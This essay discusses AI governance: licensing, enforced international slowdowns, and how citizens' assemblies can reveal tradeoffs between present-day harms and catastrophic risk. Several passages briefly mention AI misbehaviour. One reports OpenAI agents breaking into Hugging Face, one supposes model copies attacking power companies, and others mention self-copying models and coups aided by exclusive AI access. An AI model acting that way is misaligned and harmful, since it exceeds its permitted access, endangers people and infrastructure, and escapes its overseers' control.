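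Limiting the requirement to the most expensive models would spare most start-ups, and the law could forbid licence holders to buy up competitors. Some tension would remain, because having fewer companies makes inspection easier but weakens competition. Someone who fears that one undetected flaw could be fatal would consider four well-inspected companies safer than forty that nobody has time to check, but someone worried about what the four will charge, whom they will dismiss and which politicians they will fund would see their dominance as the problem.

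Neither argument offers much reassurance to someone who fears gradual disempowerment, because four licensed companies could replace human workers as thoroughly as forty unlicensed ones.

### Who would enforce an international slowdown?

Kulveit and colleagues give a strong argument for making any slowdown international and binding. A country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence gives up some of the economic benefit. If limits are voluntary and other countries don't adopt them, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least say. Kasirzadeh reaches a similar position on sudden catastrophe, which she thinks calls for centralized control like that on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring and coordinated emergency responses.

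Enforcing a slowdown would require an institution that could find large data centres, enter them and punish governments that cheated. That institution would itself hold a great deal of concentrated power, and a dominant country might use it against rivals while protecting its own companies. A proposed global assembly on the pace of AI could not search data centres, though it could give ordinary people a voice in the terms of a slowdown.

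How dangerous the authority would be depends largely on whether it may build AI as well as stop it. Forethought sees advantages in a single national project, which could end the race between developers, spend more on safety and guard its models better against theft. But Reeves ran such a project. An international body, or a government it exempted, would have the exclusive access that makes a coup easier if it continued advanced research while everyone else had stopped. An inspectorate with no research programme would be much less dangerous.

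Requiring several rival governments to approve each enforcement decision would make the inspectorate safer still, but it would also let any one of them block action against itself or an ally. Supporters who mainly fear tyranny will want more vetoes than those who mainly fear an uncontrollable system.

A slowdown that covered only more advanced models might also disappoint people concerned with present-day harms, because the software that already screens job applicants and benefit claims would stay in place. AI Now rejects the industry's whole direction, so its supporters might still favour a slowdown, but they would want it to address those systems too.

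### Power to do what?

These disputes are easier to follow if we separate the power to use AI models, the power to build better ones, and the power to stop others from doing either. A single policy can spread one of these powers while concentrating another.

| Policy | Power to use models | Power to build advanced models | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Spreads to anyone with enough computers | Spreads somewhat, since others can build on the model | Almost disappears for that model |
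| Licensing a few developers | Depends on the terms of the licence | Stays with the licence holders | Shared between company and regulator |
| Enforced international slowdown | Largely unchanged for existing models | Frozen, unless some project is exempt | Concentrated in the enforcing authority |

None of the three reduces every kind of concentration, so a person who says that AI puts too much power in too few hands could support any of them or oppose them all. In the Recursive Public, for example, participants opposed putting advanced AI under a single company or state, but also opposed a global governance agency, the sort of body that might enforce a rule against such control.

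The theme of concentrated power clarifies a debate when it leads people to ask who could refuse, inspect or switch off a system, and who would lose that ability under a particular proposal. A requirement that the government buy its AI from at least two independent suppliers is specific enough to judge this way. A voter can see that it makes the state less dependent on any one supplier but does nothing for workers replaced by either supplier's system. "Democratize AI" is too vague, because one supporter may mean free downloads, another public ownership, and a third a citizens' veto over new models, and they won't discover that they disagree until someone drafts the law.

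## How can a deliberation show the tradeoffs that a shared theme leaves open?

Organizers can show these tradeoffs by making members choose between the things a theme covers and publishing the full distribution of their choices. A hypothetical example shows what an ordinary vote leaves out.

All 100 members of a citizens' assembly vote for the statement "hold AI companies accountable". The organizers then give each member 100 points to divide between two uses of a new regulator's budget. Fifty members put 80 points on discrimination and job loss and 20 on catastrophic risk. The other fifty do the reverse.

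The average is 50 points for each use, though no member asked for that budget. The vote and the average would have been the same if all 100 people had wanted an even split. The median, also 50, doesn't show the disagreement either, and it can change sharply when one person does. If one member moves from 20 points for present-day harms to 80, the average rises to only 50.6, but the median jumps to 80.

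An even split could still be a good compromise, and the organizers can check by asking each member which budgets she would accept. If half the members would accept anything from 50 to 90 points for present-day harms, and the other half anything from 10 to 50, everybody would accept 50. If the ranges are 65 to 90 and 10 to 35, no budget is acceptable to everybody, and the regulator has learned very little from the unanimous vote.

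### Why agreement on severity doesn't settle the budget

Suppose instead that all 100 members agree that an AI-assisted pandemic is the worse danger. They put its expected harm at 100 units a year and the expected harm from biased hiring software at 20. The regulator has £10 million left to spend. Governments already spend heavily on preventing pandemics, and specialists think another £10 million would remove 1% of the expected harm, or one unit. Hardly anyone inspects hiring software, so the same money would remove 15% of that harm, or three units. The regulator should then spend the £10 million on hiring software, even though it is the less severe problem.

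The answer would change if nobody had yet taken an obvious precaution against pandemics, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA. The first £10 million might then remove 10% of the expected harm, or ten units. Members therefore need to know how far money can reduce each risk (its tractability) and what others are already doing about it, neither of which they can tell from a severity ranking.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend borrowing methods from corporate risk management, where assessors consider an event's size, its impact on the organization, its likelihood, and the "scope for further improvement in control". This last factor is close to tractability, but Sætra and Danaher leave it off their risk matrix, which plots only likelihood and impact. They tentatively put extinction by runaway AI at low likelihood and very high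 impact. They put bias at extremely high likelihood and lower impact, and the environmental effects of data centres at high likelihood and medium or low impact. Members could use this matrix to compare the risks but not to see where money would help, so an organizer should print the scope for improvement beside each risk.

Two people can also place a risk at the same point on the chart but want different things done about it. The standard choices are to tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it, or terminate the activity that causes it. Sætra and Danaher suggest that a company could acknowledge the 2023 extinction warning and still tolerate the risk for now. The signatories of another open letter wanted termination in March 2023, when they called for a temporary moratorium. Transferring a risk means making someone else bear it, which suits a company better than it suits society. If an assembly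 records only how serious its members think a risk is, it will miss these differences.

### How large is the risk, and who gains from the attention?

Sætra and Danaher also separate judging a risk from the politics of which risk gets attention. They wrote in the summer of 2023, when critics of the extinction statement were making both kinds of argument. Joanna Bryson, for instance, called existential risk a fantasy, which is a judgment about the risk. She also suspected the signatories of trying to misdirect the European Union's coming AI Act, which could be true even if the danger were real. Mark Riedl's complaint was about attention: he said that a focus on existential threats implied that "other harms are not happening or are not of consequence", and that research funding and attention are limited.

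A better estimate of the probability of extinction would not answer Riedl's criticism, and that probability does not depend on whether a signatory had selfish motives. Some critics go further and regard any attempt to measure risks objectively as political, because choosing which risks to measure already favours somebody's view of the future.

Sætra and Danaher think the two sides can at least discuss how scarce attention is. After looking at what regulators have time for, the two sides might agree that attention is less limited than Riedl feared, or that extinction risk deserves acknowledgment but no action yet. Sætra and Danaher are much less hopeful about critics who think the other side has a sinister agenda, and doubt that such people would fill in a risk matrix together.

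An assembly can separate questions of evidence from questions of politics by holding two sessions. In one, members ask witnesses how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and what would reduce it. In the other, they ask who would gain money, power or a delay in regulation if a given risk took priority, and what would drop off the agenda. This makes it harder for a witness to answer a question about evidence by attacking an opponent's motives. The survey experiments on crowding out belong in the session on politics.

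Choosing a theme can itself mean taking a side in this dispute. AlgorithmWatch published a position paper by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, whose full title continues "not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. The three writers say they also take long-term risks seriously. Still, one participant may vote for "accountability" after reading the paper because she wants less time spent on superintelligence, while another may vote for it because he wants inspectors inside AI laboratories.

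### Questions that make members choose

The simplest improvement is to ask about severity, likelihood, urgency and spending separately, so that nobody has to guess what "priority" meant. This takes a lot of time, because asking four questions about each of ten risks requires 40 answers from each member, or 80 if members answer both before and after the hearings. Lay members also have the least basis for judging likelihood. Organizers could drop that question and provide a range of specialist estimates instead, but whoever chose the specialists would then have considerable influence over the result.

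The question about spending should require members to divide a fixed number of points among the options, since they can otherwise call everything urgent. They need to know what a point buys and what the government already spends. The layout of the form also matters, because a member who is unsure may spread her points evenly. If she has 100 points and the form has four lines for present-day harms and one for catastrophic risk, she gives catastrophic risk 20 points, but with one line for each she gives it 50. Organizers can test for this by giving different forms to random halves of the assembly, although in a panel of 11 the halves would be too small to compare. Points can also suggest choices that don't exist. For example, five points may cover half an inspector's salary, but an inspector can't test half a model.

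Members should also vote on decisions likely to divide people who support the same theme. If the theme is concentrated power, they could vote on licensing and the publication of model weights. If it is accountability, they could vote on whether the regulator's first ten inspectors should go to AI laboratories or to employers that use hiring software. Organizers should expect much less agreement on these decisions than on the theme itself. According to vTaiwan, many statements about the broad agenda in the Recursive Public had at least 90% agreement, but none in the youth group's narrower discussion did. A yes-or-no vote also makes people look further apart than they are. A member who wants six inspectors in laboratories and four at employers has to vote as if she wanted all ten in laboratories.

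Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a body built around such a choice. A hundred randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing. They would select three "constitutions", documents that specify how an AI model should behave, from drafts by laboratories, researchers and the public. Companies would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts that set this condition. Because members choose among existing drafts, they can't add every principle they like. But they could still pick one document that is strict about unfair treatment and another that is strict about human control, leaving companies to decide between them. If members could pick only one, they would have to make that choice themselves.

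Members also need witnesses on both kinds of risk, which means more days or less time for each witness. Giving both kinds equal time can also make the evidence look equally good when it isn't. In Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would compile the training materials. Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to deal with AI guardrails, so an assembly would probably do better if independent people chose its witnesses.

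*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes three parallel juries, on safety, economic transition, and rights and justice, with a "meta-jury" to resolve conflicts between them. This would give each jury time to study its subject properly. But the safety jury would not hear from people who had lost their jobs, and the meta-jury would have to make the hardest comparison without having attended the original hearings, unless the organizers repeated them.

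Afterwards, organizers should publish the full distribution of answers, along with the reasons of members who disagreed with the majority. In the invented assembly, a chart with fifty people at 20 points and fifty at 80 would show the dispute. Publishing it has a political drawback, because a minister can ignore a divided assembly more easily than a united one, or quote whichever half agrees with her. Privacy is also a problem in very small groups, where neighbours may be able to guess who gave which answer.

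### When one measure serves both aims

Asking members to allocate points can also make them appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose the regulator could hire auditors able to test models for both bias and dangerous knowledge of biology, but the form has only two lines, present-day harms and catastrophic risk. A member who thinks these auditors are the best use of the money has to split her points between the two lines. The organizers could then report a disagreement between members who would have funded the same team.

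The answer is to add a line for joint measures. If all 100 members of the invented assembly put 60 points there and divide the other 40 in their original proportions, half the members give 32 points to present-day harms and 8 to catastrophic risk, and the rest do the reverse. The gap between them on present-day harms shrinks from 60 points to 24. This picture is much more accurate if the auditors can do both jobs. If they can't, the joint line is another shared theme that leaves the tradeoff open, even though it has money assigned to it. A simple check is to have members write down what the joint team would do in its first six months. If half the assembly sends the auditors to banks and the other half sends them to laboratories, most of the original dispute remains.

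Budgets also need not be fixed. The Future of Life Institute (2018), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, described funding for immediate and longer-term AI safety as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". It added that people who care mainly about social justice were more likely to work on algorithmic bias than on superintelligence, so the two fields hardly competed for staff. That argument was reasonable for research in 2018, when few people worked on advanced AI safety, but it is weaker for a regulator with one budget or a parliament that will pass one AI bill this year.

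The timing of the budget question also matters. Sætra and Danaher suggest that the two sides might join forces to pass rules covering both sets of risks while politicians are paying attention. Such an incompletely theorized agreement could fall apart if an assembly made everyone declare a budget a week before the vote. An organizer who wants the law passed would sensibly ask for the allocation afterwards, when the new regulator is planning its first year. But legislators would then write the regulator's powers without knowing what the public most wanted it to do.

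### A world assembly on the pace of AI

On September 23, 2026, political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. Its participants would decide how fast the most advanced AI should be developed. The assembly would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both AI laboratories and national governments.

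Landemore and Tang compare the races between companies and between the United States and China to a "stag hunt". Hunters who stay together can catch a stag and eat for days, but if one leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. Each hunter prefers the stag and gives up on it only if he stops trusting the others.

Whether a country should slow down depends on how much it trusts its rival to do the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two countries, racing is worth 4 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. Slowing down then has the higher expected value only if a country thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to slow down too. Landemore and Tang want to raise that confidence through verification and a witness that all parties find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who can supply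 some of the verification. But the laboratories engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to be reassured.

The comparison fails if a country would rather win than share a slowdown. If the value of racing against a rival that has slowed down changes from 4 to 12, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", quoted in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026), sounds more like this second case. An assembly might change what a government thinks its citizens want, but a trusted witness alone would not.

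Some present-day harms would fit this agenda much better than others. Job loss fits fairly well, since slower progress would give workers and schools more time to adapt. Discrimination by hiring software hardly fits, because employers already have the software and would keep using it whatever pace the assembly chose.

"Slow down" is also a shared theme. Hendrix reports five differently worded national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. People who gave that answer may have been thinking of their jobs, their children or the end of the world. The assembly could find out which by voting on what should end a slowdown. Some members would let development resume once evaluators were satisfied that people could control the models. Others would want to wait until displaced workers had other work to go to, which could easily take years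 longer.

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had set out a wider plan that August, in three tiers. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft "global constitution" for AI within months. Participants in live online discussions would then test and correct the draft. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace it. The result would not be legally binding, much like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

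People would answer questions such as what they want AI to do for them and what it should never be allowed to do. They could raise present-day harms as easily as extinction. But they could list as many prohibitions as they like, so a participant could forbid biased hiring, mass layoffs and self-copying models without giving up anything. A small addition, asking which ban officials should enforce first, would reveal much more about her priorities.

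Landemore wants results to show disagreement. She proposes reporting them by region, because people in the West may emphasize privacy and precaution, while she thinks an emphasis on development and control of data is more common in Africa and India. Regional results would still hide an even split within a country, like the one in the invented assembly. Using AI to summarize the answers could also hide minority views. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation of 25 leading AI models, which found that they tend to compress the world's moral diversity. If organizers use models like these for summaries, they should also publish the raw counts.

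### What an assembly is suited to decide

A writer called Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, distinguishes four tasks:

| Task | Xiyue's judgment |
|---|---|
| Decide what society values and how much risk it will bear | Assemblies are exceptionally well suited |
| Diagnose a technical incident | Unsuitable, because it needs speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secrecy |
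| Choose an emergency response | Set the limits in advance and let officials act within them |
| Review whether institutions acted legitimately | Well suited |

Before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, an assembly could have decided what officials may do to a company whose agents are attacking others. Afterwards, it could have judged whether officials had kept within those limits, though it would not have reconstructed how OpenAI's agents got in.

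Xiyue doesn't give present-day harms a separate place, but they fit within the work on values and the review of institutions. Members could decide how many wrongful refusals of benefits to tolerate in exchange for faster payments, and later examine whether an agency did what it promised. An allocation also belongs under the work on values, if specialists supply the facts about tractability.

The two kinds of risk conflict most directly over the limits on emergency action. Suppose officials want to switch off a model because copies of it are attacking power companies. Hospitals use the same model to schedule operations, and a welfare agency uses it to pay 200,000 families. Switching it off would reduce the risk of catastrophe but stop the payments that afternoon. To give officials answers before such an emergency, an assembly could vote on how strong the evidence for a shutdown must be, how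 long a shutdown may last without a court's approval, and whether agencies must keep enough staff to pay people by hand. Members who had all endorsed "human control of AI" would probably disagree about several of these questions.

Xiyue cites the French Citizens' Convention for Climate as an example of an assembly that handles values well. Its members turned a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals while arguing about who should bear the burden. Nobody has given an AI assembly an equivalent figure for acceptable catastrophic risk, so its members would have to argue about the target as well as the burden.

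### Five options for a global deliberation

In *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, Davies used interviews and workshops from mid-2024 to develop five options for Connected by Data. The table shows what participants would probably decide under each option and where present-day harms would fit.

| Option | What participants would decide | Where present-day harms would fit |
|---|---|---|
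| Citizens review AI summits and scientific reports | Whether officials and scientists have covered the right subjects | Wherever the summit or report puts them, though members can object |
| An independent global assembly on AI | Recommendations of their own | Beside catastrophic risk, if both get hearings |
| A series of dialogues around the world | Local views, which somebody then has to combine | Probably first in many places, because people know the systems around them |
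| A collective intelligence process that relies on technology | Which statements or proposals have wide support | On the same list as everything else |
| AI as a topic in other deliberations | One AI question within, say, an assembly on health | Very naturally, while loss of control might never come up |

The People's Panel of 2023 was a small version of the review of summits, and it showed a weakness of that option, which is that members can complain that an official agenda is too narrow but have less time to build their own. An independent assembly is the best place for a full allocation, since the same people can hear about every risk before they divide the points. It is also likely to be the most expensive option, because it would need members from many countries and interpreters for them.

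Local dialogues are cheaper and reach more people, but their results are hard to combine. If a meeting in Nairobi discusses the pay of workers who label data and a meeting in London discusses runaway AI, the organizers hear two concerns, but no participant has weighed one against the other. Using the same short allocation form at the end of every meeting would help, although people in Nairobi would then be judging runaway AI without having heard evidence about it.

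An assembly that considers AI alongside other issues can show how members weigh AI against those issues, which an assembly only on AI can't. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organizers were setting up a global assembly that would focus first on climate. If it took up AI, members could divide their points between AI and flood defences as well as between AI risks. Governments make that choice every year, and members might well decide that both halves of the invented assembly had asked for too much.
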